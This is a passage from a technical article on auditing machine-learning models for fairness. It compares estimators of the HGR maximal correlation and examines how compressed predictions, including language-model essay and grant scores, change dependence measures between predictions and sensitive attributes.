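HGR measures dependence on sex, ethnicity or age on the same scale from 0 to 1, and it doesn't require the groups to have an order. It can also measure dependence on a combination of several attributes.

The earlier model gave a score of 40 to young men and old women and 60 to everyone else. The HGR between its score and either sex or age group alone is 0, but the HGR between its score and the two together is 1.

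According to *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022), the HGR of independent pairs taken together is the maximum of their individual values, not the sum. Suppose an insurer's car premium depends only on sex, its home premium depends only on age, and the two pairs are independent of each other. If HGR is 0.3 for each pair, it is also 0.3 between the two premiums taken together and the two attributes taken together. An insurer could therefore add a new form of dependence without raising its HGR, as long as the new one was no stronger than the old. Mutual information would rise, because it is the sum over independent pairs.

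In *A Maximal Correlation Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2022) include the weaker patterns that HGR leaves out by using several pairs of functions, each uncorrelated with the others, and adding up the pairs' correlations. The total can exceed 1 and is harder to interpret than HGR.

### What the number hides

HGR shows neither which group gets the higher predictions nor whether the groups differ in their averages at all. In the running example, group B scores five points higher on average. In the variant with equal means, group B's predictions are only more spread out. The two values of HGR are close:

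| | Running example | Equal means, unequal spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.451 | 0 |
| KS distance | 0.383 | 0.161 |
| HGR | 0.452 | 0.400 |
| Chance of being in B at a prediction of 40 | 12% | 69% |
| Chance of being in B at a prediction of 50 | 50% | 33% |
| Chance of being in B at a prediction of 60 | 88% | 69% |

The difference between these findings matters to anyone deciding what to do about the model, because the first favours group B at every cut-off and the second favours it only at high ones.

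The functions f and g contain the missing information. *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (Giuliani and Lombardi, 2025) recommends plotting them, and restricts both to polynomials so that the coefficients show, for example, whether a relationship is mainly quadratic. With two groups, only f needs a plot, and the best f is the chance of being in group B. It rises steadily in the running example and is U-shaped in the variant. The overall sign of f and g is arbitrary, so for a numerical attribute the auditor has to read the two plots together. If the attribute is age, for example, a rising f means higher predictions for older people only if g also rises.

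HGR also doesn't show how many people a dependence affects. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to an ethnic group whose members always get a score of 0, which nobody else gets. All the other groups have the same score distribution, so HGR would be 0 without the small group. If f indicates a score of 0 and g indicates membership of the small group, their correlation is 1. HGR is therefore 1, although the JSD is only 0.011 bits.

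Arató, Katona and colleagues (2021), in *Rényi 100, Quantitative and Qualitative (In)dependence*, consider this instability a serious flaw. They propose a new list of requirements, including that a tiny change in the distribution must not cause a large change in the measure. Maximal correlation does not satisfy these requirements. They also prove that no measure can satisfy them and remain unchanged under every one-to-one transformation, so Rényi's list is incompatible with theirs. They prefer distance correlation, a standardized form of the distance covariance that Lee, Antonio and colleagues used as a penalty.

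This sensitivity is partly an advantage in an audit, because a model that completely singles out a very small minority is a legitimate concern. But an HGR near 1 could mean that the model treats almost everyone according to their group, or only one person in 1,000. The auditor therefore needs to check how many people have the values that f and g pick out.

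## Estimating maximal correlation from a finite sample

Every value of HGR given so far comes from a known distribution. HGR can be estimated from a sample by searching for the functions f and g that give the highest correlation among the people in it, but the choice of functions must be limited. Otherwise, the search can return 1 even when the two variables are independent.

Suppose a model gives five people of different ages these predictions, which have nothing to do with age:

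| Age | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 52 | 45 | 55 | 47 | 51 |

Pearson's correlation is exactly 0 and Spearman's is −0.1. Let g replace each age with the prediction for the person of that age, so that 20 becomes 52, 30 becomes 45 and so on. If f leaves the predictions unchanged, f and g give the same value for each of the five people, so their correlation is 1. This works for any predictions and any number of people, as long as no two people share an age.

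With two groups, the sample maximal correlation is also 1 if no two people have the same prediction, since f can replace each prediction with the group code of the person who received it. Shuffling the ages or groups wouldn't expose the problem, because the shuffled data also give a correlation of 1.

The functions do not generalize to new people. If five more people of the same ages have predictions of 48, 53, 50, 44 and 55, the correlation between their predictions and the old values of g is only 0.06.

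Giuliani and Lombardi illustrate the failure with a jagged line that passes through every data point, and note that any model flexible enough to do this has the same problem. A usable estimator therefore has to restrict f and g enough to avoid fitting noise, but not so much that it misses real patterns.

The cost of flexibility is easy to calculate when f leaves the prediction unchanged and g is a polynomial in age of degree d. If the two are independent, the squared correlation in a sample of n people averages d / (n − 1). For the five people above, a polynomial of degree 4 gives 4/4 = 1. For 200 people, the square root of this average is:

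| Degree of g | 1 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical correlation under independence | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1 |

Letting f vary too increases the overestimate. With polynomials of degree 5 for both variables, the estimated maximal correlation in samples of 200 people averages about 0.25 even when the variables are independent.

### Averages and random waves

The oldest estimator is alternating conditional expectations (ACE), which Breiman and Friedman published in 1985. *Detection and Enforcement of Non-Linear Correlations for Fair and Robust Machine Learning* (Giuliani, 2025) describes it as a loop. It starts with a guess at f and sets g, for each value of the attribute, to the average of f among the people with that value. It then resets f, for each prediction, to the average of g among the people with that prediction. It rescales the functions and repeats both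 steps until the fit stops improving.

For example, in the previous section's table of grades, 10% of people in group A have a low grade, 80% a middle grade and 10% a high grade. In group B, the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. If the initial f is 1 for low grades and 0 for the others, its average is 0.1 in group A and 0.3 in group B, and these averages become the values of g. Averaging g among the people with each grade gives a new f of 0.25 for low and high grades and 0.17 for middle grades. After one round, f is therefore higher for the extreme grades, which are more common in group B, and the correlation between f and g is 0.41, the same as from the singular values.

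If ages are recorded exactly, there may be only one person at each age. The average of f at that age is then that person's value, which again gives a correlation of 1. Programs therefore average f over people of similar ages, and the result depends on how wide an age range they use.

The randomized dependence coefficient (RDC), which Lopez-Paz, Hennig and Schölkopf introduced in 2013, uses random curves instead. It converts both variables to ranks and passes the ranks through a fixed number of sine waves with random frequencies. It then takes a weighted sum of the waves for each variable, choosing the weights that make the two sums as correlated as possible. This last step, canonical correlation analysis, is standard linear algebra and very fast.

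RDC's drawback is that its estimate for the same data changes with the random waves used. When Giuliani and Lombardi ran it with 30 random seeds, the results varied slightly from seed to seed, with occasional jumps. Fixing the seed makes an audit reproducible, but the choice of seed is still arbitrary.

### Kernel density and neural networks

Mary and colleagues' 2019 method applies the singular-value idea to continuous variables. It estimates the joint density of the prediction and the attribute by kernel smoothing, evaluates it on a grid, and treats the resulting values as a table to compute either the singular values or the χ² upper bound. Grari and colleagues objected in 2019 that the method always used a Gaussian kernel with a rule-of-thumb bandwidth, which may not suit all data.

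As with JSD, smoothing tends to hide dependence. If the prediction and age are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, smoothing each by 0.4 standard deviations lowers the correlation to 0.5 / 1.16 ≈ 0.43. The grid also affects the result, and Giuliani and Lombardi consider its effect hard to predict. The χ² version provides no f or g to plot, so an auditor who gets a high value can't see what caused it.

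Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, in *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features*, published in 2020, used two neural networks, one for f and one for g. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a small batch of people and compute both networks' outputs.
2. Rescale each network's outputs to mean 0 and variance 1 within the batch.
3. Multiply each person's two outputs and average the products, which gives the correlation.
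4. Adjust the weights of both networks slightly to increase it.

The method was tested on four curved relationships, with 500 pairs of values for each. Pearson's correlation was 0 for all four, but HGR was 1 before noise was added. The networks' estimates of HGR reached 1 on all four. RDC and the kernel density method were less accurate on the two hardest relationships, which had jumps or rapid oscillations.

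With noise, the networks always gave the highest estimates. Grari and colleagues took this as a sign of accuracy, reasoning that networks can represent only some functions, so their estimate can't exceed the value for the best functions. But this limit applies to the best functions for the sample, and their value can be 1 even when the variables are independent, as in the example of the five people. An estimate from a sample can therefore easily be higher than the HGR of the population.

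The choice of estimator can change the conclusion of an audit. In their 2019 experiments, Grari and colleagues applied three estimators to the same predictions on held-out data:

| Model and sensitive attribute | Two networks | Kernel density | RDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child poverty, share of women in the area | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Motor insurance claims, driver's age | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Violent crime, ethnic make-up of the community | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
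| Violent crime, after training for fairness | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The fairer crime model had almost no remaining dependence when measured with kernel density, but about half of it was left when measured with networks. The test sets held only about 400 communities, and the table doesn't show whether the networks fitted noise or found a real pattern that the other methods missed.

### Polynomials

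Giuliani and Lombardi's 2025 estimator is meant to make the limit on flexibility easy to see and control. It restricts f and g to polynomials:

f(Ŷ) = α₁Ŷ + α₂Ŷ² + … + α_h Ŷ^h

g(S) = β₁S + β₂S² + … + β_k S^k.

The auditor chooses the degrees h and k of the polynomials f and g. The computer then centres all the terms and searches for the coefficients that minimize the average of (f(Ŷ) − g(S))², while keeping the variance of g at 1. If f and g have correlation r, the best scaling of f leaves an average squared error of 1 − r², so the smallest error gives the highest correlation. Once the degrees are fixed, the same data always give the same answer, which helps a company and a regulator check each other's figures.

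A faster version transforms only one variable at a time. It uses ordinary least squares to fit the prediction with a polynomial in the attribute, then the attribute with a polynomial in the prediction, and keeps the higher correlation. This is enough for the U-shaped insurance premium, where a polynomial of degree 2 in age gives a correlation of 1. It fails when both variables need transforming, as with the points spread evenly over a disc in the previous section.

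With two groups, the choice of g makes no difference, so the fast version loses no accuracy. An auditor can regress the group code on Ŷ, Ŷ² and Ŷ³ in any statistics package and take the square root of R², the share of variance explained. For a very large sample from the running example, this gives 0.45, the true HGR.

Raising a degree cannot lower the fitted correlation, so an auditor can increase the degrees until the value stops rising noticeably. Giuliani and Lombardi did this for three standard datasets, pairing child poverty with income in American census areas, violent crime with the share of white residents, and personal income with age. They concluded that degrees of about 3 were enough. In the thesis, Giuliani uses the same charts to identify the best pairs of degrees as 2 and 3, 3 and 2, and 2 and 1.

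These charts show the dependence between the attribute and the target, not between the attribute and a model's predictions, and three datasets are too few to support a general rule. In the variant of the running example with equal means and unequal spreads, the true HGR is 0.40. A degree-3 polynomial gives only 0.34, because it can't level off at both ends of the scale as the best f does, while a degree-4 polynomial gives 0.39.

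Auditing a model trained to be fair may also require a higher degree. Giuliani warns that if training penalizes only low-degree dependence, the model can shift the dependence into patterns that the penalty doesn't detect. The thesis uses degree 5 throughout for this reason. An auditor who knows which measure the developer penalized in training should also use a more flexible measure or a different kind of measure.

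### Ranks in place of values

Polynomials and networks both maximize Pearson's correlation, which a single extreme value can dominate. Suppose 200 people's predictions and attributes are independent, and one more person is 20 standard deviations above average on both. That person raises Pearson's correlation to about 0.67 but Spearman's to only about 0.015. A flexible f and g can also create extreme values by giving one person a huge output from both.

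Stocksieker and Pommeret, in *SHGR* (NeurIPS 2025), therefore look for the f and g with the highest Spearman correlation. They also use neural networks, but rank the outputs before computing the correlation, so raising one person's output when it is already the highest doesn't change the result. Ranks change in jumps, so they are unsuitable for the usual way of training networks, and the method replaces them with a smooth approximation during training.

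The measure is zero only under independence, as HGR is, but the two have different scales. For jointly normal variables with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, HGR is 0.5 and Spearman's coefficient is 0.48. A tolerance set for one measure therefore shouldn't be applied to the other. The definition also assumes continuous variables. For categories such as sex, Stocksieker and Pommeret offer a version that uses other correlation measures.

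Using ranks doesn't remove the need to limit the functions. In the example of the five people, f and g are identical, so their ranks agree perfectly and Spearman's correlation is also 1. Stocksieker and Pommeret warn that overly flexible networks can inflate the score.

The six estimators differ in what an auditor has to decide and can check:

| Estimator | Main settings | Same result every run? | Can f and g be inspected? | Typical error |
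|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Width of the averages | Yes | Plots | Loses accuracy with noise and outliers |
| RDC | Number and frequencies of waves | No | Plots | False correlation in independent data |
| Kernel density | Bandwidth and grid | Yes | Not in the χ² version | Too low |
| Two networks | Size and length of training | No | Plots | Too high |
| Polynomials | Two degrees | Yes | Plots and coefficients | Misses patterns above the chosen degree, sensitive to outliers |
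| Networks with ranks | Size, length of training, significance rule | No | Plots | Inflated if the networks are too flexible |

Researchers have adapted some of these methods to related measures. Giuliani and Lombardi's *Achieving Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness by Constructing a Maximal Correlation Latent Space* uses a network to estimate Generalized Disparate Impact, which, unlike HGR, depends on the scale of the predictions.

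### Accuracy on known relationships

Giuliani's thesis compares five HGR estimators on 11 relationships, including straight lines, parabolas, a step, a sine curve and a circle. It also tests Pearson's correlation and a benchmark, which is the Pearson correlation after applying the transformations that generated the data, such as squaring both coordinates of a circle. Each dataset has about 1,000 points, and each relationship is tested at 16 noise levels, from zero to three times the standard deviation of the underlying curve. With ten draws of noise and ten random seeds for each case, there are 123,200 runs in total.

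Most estimates were close to the benchmark. The polynomial estimator, with degree 5 for both variables, was close in every case except y = sin(x²). The faster version failed on the circle, as expected. Kernel density estimation gave values that were too low even without noise, but Giuliani notes that these results differ from those Mary and colleagues reported, even though the code was almost unchanged from theirs. The two networks gave higher values than the other methods, and on the circle they exceeded the benchmark.

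To test whether the networks' advantage was real, Giuliani applied the fitted f and g from each run, without refitting, to nine new datasets with the same relationship and fresh noise. The advantage disappeared for every relationship except y = sin(x²), where it shrank. Plots for a noisy circle suggest that this happened because the networks' curves bent irregularly to follow individual points, while the polynomials were unstable mainly at the edges. Polynomials of degree 2, which match the equation of a circle, were even more stable.

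This is strong evidence that the networks had been fitting noise, at least with the settings used. It also undermines the assumption that the highest estimate on noisy data is the best.

Stocksieker and Pommeret's experiments rely on a similar assumption. They simulated 11 variables with five curved relationships among them, such as a cube, a sine and an exponential, and compared each method's correlations with the noise-free values. Without noise, ACE and the rank-based networks were the most accurate overall. RDC detected the five relationships well but also reported correlations between unrelated variables. When they added noise, ACE quickly became less accurate, and the rank-based networks stayed closest to the reference values.

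The noisy tests still used the reference values for data without noise. Stocksieker and Pommeret note that the true correlation is unknown once there is noise, and they count higher values as a sign of robustness. But noise generally lowers the true correlation, so a method can score well by overestimating it. Testing the fitted functions on new data, as Giuliani did, would have been more informative.

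### Independent data and outliers

For an audit, false alarms matter as much as missed patterns. Stocksieker and Pommeret generated ten independent normal variables and estimated the correlation between every pair, which should be zero. The rank-based networks' estimates stayed close to zero. The paper's summary rates each method from one to three stars, and gives the rank-based networks and ACE three stars for avoiding false correlations. RDC, the two ordinary networks and both polynomial versions get one.

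The comparison slightly favors the rank-based method, because that method sets every correlation that isn't statistically significant to zero. The other estimators would also look better with this rule. The significance test also assumes that f and g were fixed in advance, but the networks learn them by maximizing the correlation on the same data. The p-values are therefore too small, especially for more flexible networks.

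The outlier test provides stronger evidence for using ranks. Stocksieker and Pommeret added extreme values to independent data and summed the errors over the whole correlation matrix. The total was about 30 for ACE, the ordinary networks, both polynomial versions and Pearson's correlation, or roughly 0.3 per pair for ten variables. Kernel density and RDC had smaller but clear errors, while the errors for Spearman's coefficient and the rank-based networks stayed near zero.

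An auditor who prefers polynomials can get much of this protection by converting the predictions and a numerical attribute to ranks before fitting. The conversion doesn't change HGR if there are no ties, though it might change the polynomial degree needed to capture a pattern.

Small samples cause problems even without outliers. Giuliani and Lombardi trained models to predict violent crime while keeping the estimated HGR between the predictions and the share of white residents below 0.3. HGR rose from 0.28 on the training data to 0.37 on the roughly 400 held-out communities with the polynomial estimator, and from 0.30 to 0.46 with the network-based one. In the same experiment on the two larger datasets, HGR was almost the same on training and held-out data. The increase could mean that the crime models' fairness didn't carry over to new communities, that the estimators overfitted the small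 held-out sample, or both.

Each of the two 2025 comparisons was done by the inventors of one of the methods, and in each their own method did best. Both found ordinary networks risky, but polynomials were stable in Giuliani's tests and prone to false correlations in Stocksieker and Pommeret's. Both findings are plausible, because the upward error from fitting a few coefficients matters most when the true dependence is zero, and Giuliani tested mostly strong relationships at low noise, in samples of about 1,000, where that error is small.

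### Run time

Giuliani timed the estimators on samples of 11 to about a million points. RDC was the fastest after Pearson correlation, and the two networks were the slowest. The kernel density estimator slowed the most as the sample grew. For the polynomial version that transforms one variable at a time, fitting by ordinary least squares was nearly 100 times faster than using a general-purpose optimizer.

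Stocksieker and Pommeret's networks took five or six seconds to estimate every pairwise correlation among ten variables from 2,000 observations, on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. ACE was almost instantaneous. When each variable was compared with all the others together, the rank-based networks took 23 seconds and the full polynomial version took almost 14 minutes.

For a single prediction and a single attribute, any of these methods is fast enough. Speed matters when the auditor repeats the estimate hundreds of times, for example to find the noise floor by shuffling the attribute.

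### A procedure for an audit

Overfitting inflates a correlation only on the data used to choose f and g. An auditor can avoid the inflation by choosing the functions on one half of the sample and measuring the correlation on the other:

1. Before seeing any results, write down the estimator, its settings and the random seed for the split. Polynomials of degree 3 are a reasonable default for a few hundred people, and degree 5 for several thousand.
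2. Divide the people at random into two halves, with the same share of each group in both.
3. Fit f and g on one half.
4. Apply the same f and g to the other half, without refitting, and report the correlation there.
5. Plot f and g, and check how many people have the values that they pick out.

Fixing the settings first prevents the auditor from trying several estimators and reporting the most convenient result. The estimators differ enough on the crime data that doing so could change the conclusion.

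In the second half of the sample, f and g are fixed functions, so their correlation is an ordinary Pearson correlation. If the prediction and the attribute are independent, it averages about zero and can be negative, so there is no noise floor. The usual tests and confidence intervals apply, unless extreme values make them unreliable. The population correlation between any fixed f and g can't exceed HGR, so apart from sampling error the result is a lower bound on HGR.

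Suppose 200 people from the running example, where HGR is 0.45, are split into two halves, and f is a polynomial of degree 3 fitted on the first half. The correlation averages about 0.48 on the first half and about 0.43 on the second, where it is lower than HGR because the fitted f is slightly wrong. If the predictions were independent of the group, the typical value would be 0.17 on the first half and the average would be about 0 on the second.

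Splitting the sample makes the estimate less precise. With only 100 people in the second half, a measured correlation of 0.43 is consistent with a population value from about 0.26 to 0.58. The auditor can swap the two halves, repeat the procedure and average the results, which uses everyone's data for both purposes. But the two results aren't fully independent, so the auditor shouldn't calculate the margin of error as if they came from separate samples.

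A value near zero on the second half doesn't prove independence. The polynomials may have been too simple for the pattern, or the first half too small to find it. Comparing the plots of f and g from the two halves helps tell these cases apart. If f is U-shaped in both, the pattern is probably real even if the correlation is low. If f bends upwards in one half and downwards in the other while g keeps the same shape, the fit is probably noise.

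## What changes when predictions are less dispersed than the target

In the running example, the standardized gap d doubles from 0.5 for the target to 1 for the predictions because the predictions vary less than the marks. Predictions are normally less dispersed than the target, and this can raise a dependence measure, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how it arises.

### Why good predictions vary less than outcomes

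Suppose two students have the same values on every feature a model uses, but one gets a mark of 40 and the other gets 60. The model has to give both the same prediction, and 50 minimizes the squared error. The 20-point difference between their marks does not appear in the predictions.

A least-squares model, which minimizes the average squared error, ideally predicts the average outcome among people with the same features. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the target into two parts:

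Var(Y) = Var(Ŷ) + average variance of Y among people with the same features.

The second part is zero only if the features determine Y completely. Otherwise the predictions vary less than the target. Within each group of the running example, the target's variance of 100 splits into 25 for the predictions and 75 for the second part.

The ratio Var(Ŷ) / Var(Y) is R², the share of the variance that the model explains. Its square root, the spread ratio, is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the target. For an ideal least-squares model, the spread ratio also equals the correlation between Ŷ and Y. In the running example, it is 0.5 within each group but 0.54 in the whole population, because the gap between the groups adds 6.25 to both variances.

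Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, describe the same shrinkage starting from the outcome. Among people whose outcome is y, the average prediction of a linear least-squares model is

overall mean + R² × (y − overall mean).

In the running example, R² is 0.29 for the whole population, so the average prediction is about 56 for students with a mark of 70 and about 44 for students with a mark of 30.

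Restoring the spread would make the predictions less accurate. If the modeller stretched them around each group's mean until their standard deviation was 10, the mean squared error would rise from 75 to 100, the same error as predicting the group's average mark for everyone in it.

### How compressed real scores are

Rangel and Davalos, who reported the spread ratio of 0.62 for essay grades in November 2026, found compression in all 18 open-weight language models they tested. Across these models, 97% of grades were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of human grades. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans graded 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans graded 1. Grades can be compressed even when the average error is close to zero. Kimi-K2.6's grades were only 0.01 points too low on average, but they were as compressed as the other models' grades.

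The models in this study followed a grading rubric and weren't trained on the human grades, so the law of total variance doesn't guarantee that their grades vary less than the human grades. Still, their grades are narrower by roughly the amount their limited accuracy would justify. The median rank correlation between model and human grades was 0.53, so a least-squares model of similar accuracy would have a spread ratio of about 0.53, slightly lower than the observed 0.62.

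The instructions given to a language model can also change the spread. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared a short prompt, which gave little more than the scale and the names of any traits to grade, with one containing the full rubric. The table shows the standard deviations for their best model, Llama-3.1-70B:

| Score | Human raters | Short prompt | Full rubric |
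|---|---|---|---|
| Overall essay grade, 1 to 6 | 1.01 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Grammar, 1 to 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

Putting the full rubric in the prompt raised the spread ratio for the overall grade from 0.71 to 0.90 but lowered it for grammar from 0.78 to 0.54. Two audits of the same model on the same essays could therefore produce different standardized gaps only because their prompts differed, even if the average gap stayed the same.

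Predictions were compressed even more for research grants. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six language models score 2,267 British applications. Scores from the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had standard deviations of 0.25 to 0.35 in the four funding calls, compared with 0.81 to 0.87 for the reviewers' scores.

Part of this came from averaging each application's score over ten runs. Averaging reduces random variation between runs but leaves the expected group means unchanged, so it raises the standardized gap. In the running example, the variance within each group is 25. If 9 of that were random variation between runs, averaging ten runs would cut the variance to 16.9 and raise d from 1 to 1.22.

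### The gap and the spread can shrink by different amounts

Let λ be the share of the gap between the group means that remains in the predictions, and b the share of the standard deviation within each group that remains. Then

d for Ŷ = (λ × gap in Y) / (b × standard deviation of Y) = (λ / b) × d for Y.

When two groups have fixed sizes and normal predictions with equal spreads, the rank correlations, KS distance, JSD and HGR depend only on d and increase with it. They therefore rise if λ is greater than b, fall if λ is less than b and stay the same if λ equals b.

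The table applies this to the running example's target, with b = 0.5 throughout:

| | Target | Everything halved | Gap kept | Gap mostly lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | – | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mean gap | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Standard deviation within a group | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Standardized gap d | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Spearman | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| KS distance | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.383 | 0.099 |
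| JSD in bits | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.161 | 0.011 |
| HGR | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

If a company moves every score halfway towards the overall average, the gap between the groups' average predictions halves to 2.5 points and the spread halves too, so the scale-invariant measures don't change.

In the "gap kept" column, which is the running example, the KS distance, Spearman's coefficient and HGR almost double. JSD grows roughly with the square of d, so it rises more, by a factor of 3.7.

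An accurate model keeps the whole gap if the sensitive attribute is one of its inputs. An ideal least-squares prediction is the average outcome among people with the same features. If those people are all in the same group, the predictions for each group average to that group's average outcome. So λ is 1, while b is the square root of R² within the group. Unless the model predicts perfectly, b is below 1 and the predictions have a larger standardized gap than the target. The same applies if the other inputs reveal the group almost perfectly.

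Mohamed and Schuller (2022), in *Normalise for Fairness*, give an example with such inputs. They trained models on 15-second videos to predict how strangers would rate the speaker's personality, using features of the face, voice and scene. For openness, the correlation between being female and the score was 0.16 in the human ratings and 0.26 in the predictions. This means d rose from about 0.33 to 0.54, a factor of 1.7. The rise could come from a model that kept the whole gap and 60% of the spread, or from one that exaggerated the gap and kept more of the spread. For the job interview suitability score, the correlation barely changed, from 0.08 to 0.09.

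Mohamed and Schuller also found that the predictions had more mutual information with the protected attributes than the ratings did, and they interpret this as a sign that the model exploited an unfair advantage. The increase alone doesn't show that. In the running example, the predictions have nearly four times as much mutual information with the group as the target does, yet they reproduce the average gap exactly. To find out whether a model exaggerates a gap, the auditor has to compare the predicted and actual gaps in the original units.

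### When the features carry little information about the group

*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) gives an example in which the target's distribution differs between two groups but the features' distribution does not. The target has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and its means are −1 and 1, so d is 2. Any prediction made from the features alone is independent of the group. The best such prediction keeps all the variation within the groups and none of the gap between their means, so b is 1 and λ is 0.

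Most models fall between this example and one that has the group as an input. Lee and Chen give an intermediate case in which the group is related to the prediction only through the outcome, as happens, for example, when the predictions satisfy separation. In that case, λ equals R². For a modest gap, b is close to √R², so λ/b is too. With an R² of 0.25, λ is 0.25 and b is about 0.5, as in the "gap mostly lost" column, and d falls by about half.

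*Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) describes a similar loss in poverty estimates made from satellite images. Prediction pulls the averages of an aid programme's recipients and non-recipients towards the overall average, so the programme seems less effective than it was. Shrinkage reduces group differences in the original units if λ is below 1, but on a standardized scale only if λ is also below b.

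Lee and Chen propose a regression method that removes the shrinkage by forcing the average prediction to rise by one point for each point of the outcome. For an ordinary linear regression with an intercept, this means multiplying each prediction's distance from the mean by 1/R². In the running example, R² is 0.29, so the multiplier is 3.4 and the predicted gap between the groups would grow from 5 points to 17, although the true gap is 5. The correction recovers the true gap only if the group is related to the prediction solely through the outcome, which isn't the case here.

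### When one group's predictions shrink more

Suppose a lender has short payment records for group A and long ones for group B. The outcome it wants to predict has the same distribution in both groups, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 12.5. The predictions also average 50 in both groups, but their standard deviation is 5 in group A and 10 in group B, because the lender has less information about A.

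The predictions then have the same mean in both groups but different spreads. The rank correlations are zero, but the KS distance is 0.16 and HGR is 0.40. All of these measures are zero for the target, so under-dispersion created the dependence. At a cut-off of 60, the lender would accept 2.3% of group A and 15.9% of group B, although 21% of each group has an outcome above 60.

Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, separate this problem from a difference in means. For a linear model with normally distributed features, they measure unfairness as

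variance of the group means + variance of the group standard deviations.

In the running example, the means are each 2.5 points from their average and the standard deviations are equal, so the difference in means contributes 6.25 to unfairness and the difference in standard deviations contributes 0. In the lending example, these contributions are reversed. The totals are the same, but the remedies may differ. The lender could reduce the unfairness due to unequal standard deviations by collecting better records on group A.

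### Bins and bandwidths taken from the target

Scale-invariant measures stay the same under uniform compression only if the method used to estimate them adapts to the compressed scale. Suppose the predictions average 44 in group A and 46 in group B, with a standard deviation of 2 in each. The standardized gap is 1, so JSD should be 0.161 bits. But the auditor uses bins 10 points wide, which suited the target:

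| | 30 to 40 | 40 to 50 | 50 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.3% | 97.6% | 0.1% |
| Group B | 0.1% | 97.6% | 2.3% |

Nearly everyone is in the middle bin, and JSD is 0.017 bits, about a tenth of the true value. Bins of the same width with boundaries at 35, 45 and 55 would give 0.109 bits, and four bins divided at 43, 45 and 47 would give 0.145 bits.

The problem affects other methods too. If the auditor compares the CDFs only at multiples of 10, the largest gap is 0.021 instead of 0.383. Kernel smoothing with a bandwidth based on the target can be almost as bad. For 100 people per group and a target standard deviation of 10, the usual rule of thumb gives a bandwidth of 4.2 points, which would cut the JSD between the groups' predictions to about 0.03 bits.

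Bins fixed in the units of the target are particularly misleading for comparing models, because the model with the most compressed predictions will tend to look the fairest. To avoid this, the auditor can set the bin boundaries at percentiles of the pooled predictions. The boundaries then move with the predictions, so any rescaling that preserves order leaves the result unchanged. With a single model, the auditor can also divide the predictions by their standard deviation before smoothing.

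### Near-constant and rounded predictions

Mohamed and Schuller tried adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to recover the protected attribute. Some of the resulting models made predictions they call "fair but useless". These models predicted the ratings poorly, probably because they gave almost the same score to everyone.

Nearly constant predictions are useless, but a scale-invariant measure of their dependence on the group may still be high. If the group averages are 49.99 and 50.01 and the standard deviation is 0.02, then d is 1, the KS distance is 0.383 and HGR is 0.45, as in the running example. These values stay the same however close the predictions get to a constant. If the predictions become exactly constant, KS and JSD drop to zero, while the correlations and HGR are undefined because the predictions have no variance. Tiny computational errors in a constant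 model can therefore produce a high measured dependence if they happen to differ by group.

The auditor can prevent this by rounding predictions to the smallest unit that matters in use, such as a cent or a tenth of a mark. If the system publishes rounded scores, those are the ones to audit.

The effect of rounding compressed predictions can depend heavily on where the rounding boundaries fall. If two groups average 44 and 46 with a standard deviation of 2, rounding to the nearest ten gives almost everyone a 40 or a 50. The boundary at 45 is midway between the two averages, so the KS distance stays at 0.383. If both groups scored five points higher, almost everyone would get a 50, and the distance would be 0.021. This low value is correct for the rounded scores, but the full dependence will return if the company later releases the unrounded ones. An auditor with access to the unrounded scores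 should therefore report both results.

### Whether scale should matter

*Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, by Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi, argues that HGR can't detect a reduction in discrimination that comes from shrinking the scale of the predictions. If a company recommends salaries that differ by 5,000 euros on average between men and women, and then shrinks all differences between recommendations to a hundredth of their size, the average gap falls to 50 euros, but HGR, KS, JSD and the rank correlations stay the same.

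When scores serve only to rank people, there is a good argument for a measure that doesn't depend on their scale. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann of the German credit bureau SCHUFA point out in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) that the result of a logistic regression can be reported as a probability or as the linear score behind it. Both rank people identically and would probably lead to the same decisions, so they should get the same fairness rating. Becker and colleagues also warn that a company could reduce a scale-dependent measure by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups are similar and squeezing the parts where they differ, without improving anyone's position in the ranking.

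Thelwall and colleagues judged their models' accuracy only by rank correlation because funders use the scores to rank applications. If a funder has money for 50 projects, compressing all the scores doesn't change which 50 it selects.

Both positions are right for different uses. The objection applies to premiums, salaries and other predictions that people pay or receive directly, and the reply applies to a fixed number of places. Neither fully covers a fixed cut-off in the units of the target, such as a pass mark of 60:

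| Share at or above 60 | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10.6% | 22.7% | 2.1 |
| Everything halved | 1.2% | 4.0% | 3.3 |
| Gap kept (running example) | 0.6% | 6.7% | 10.8 |

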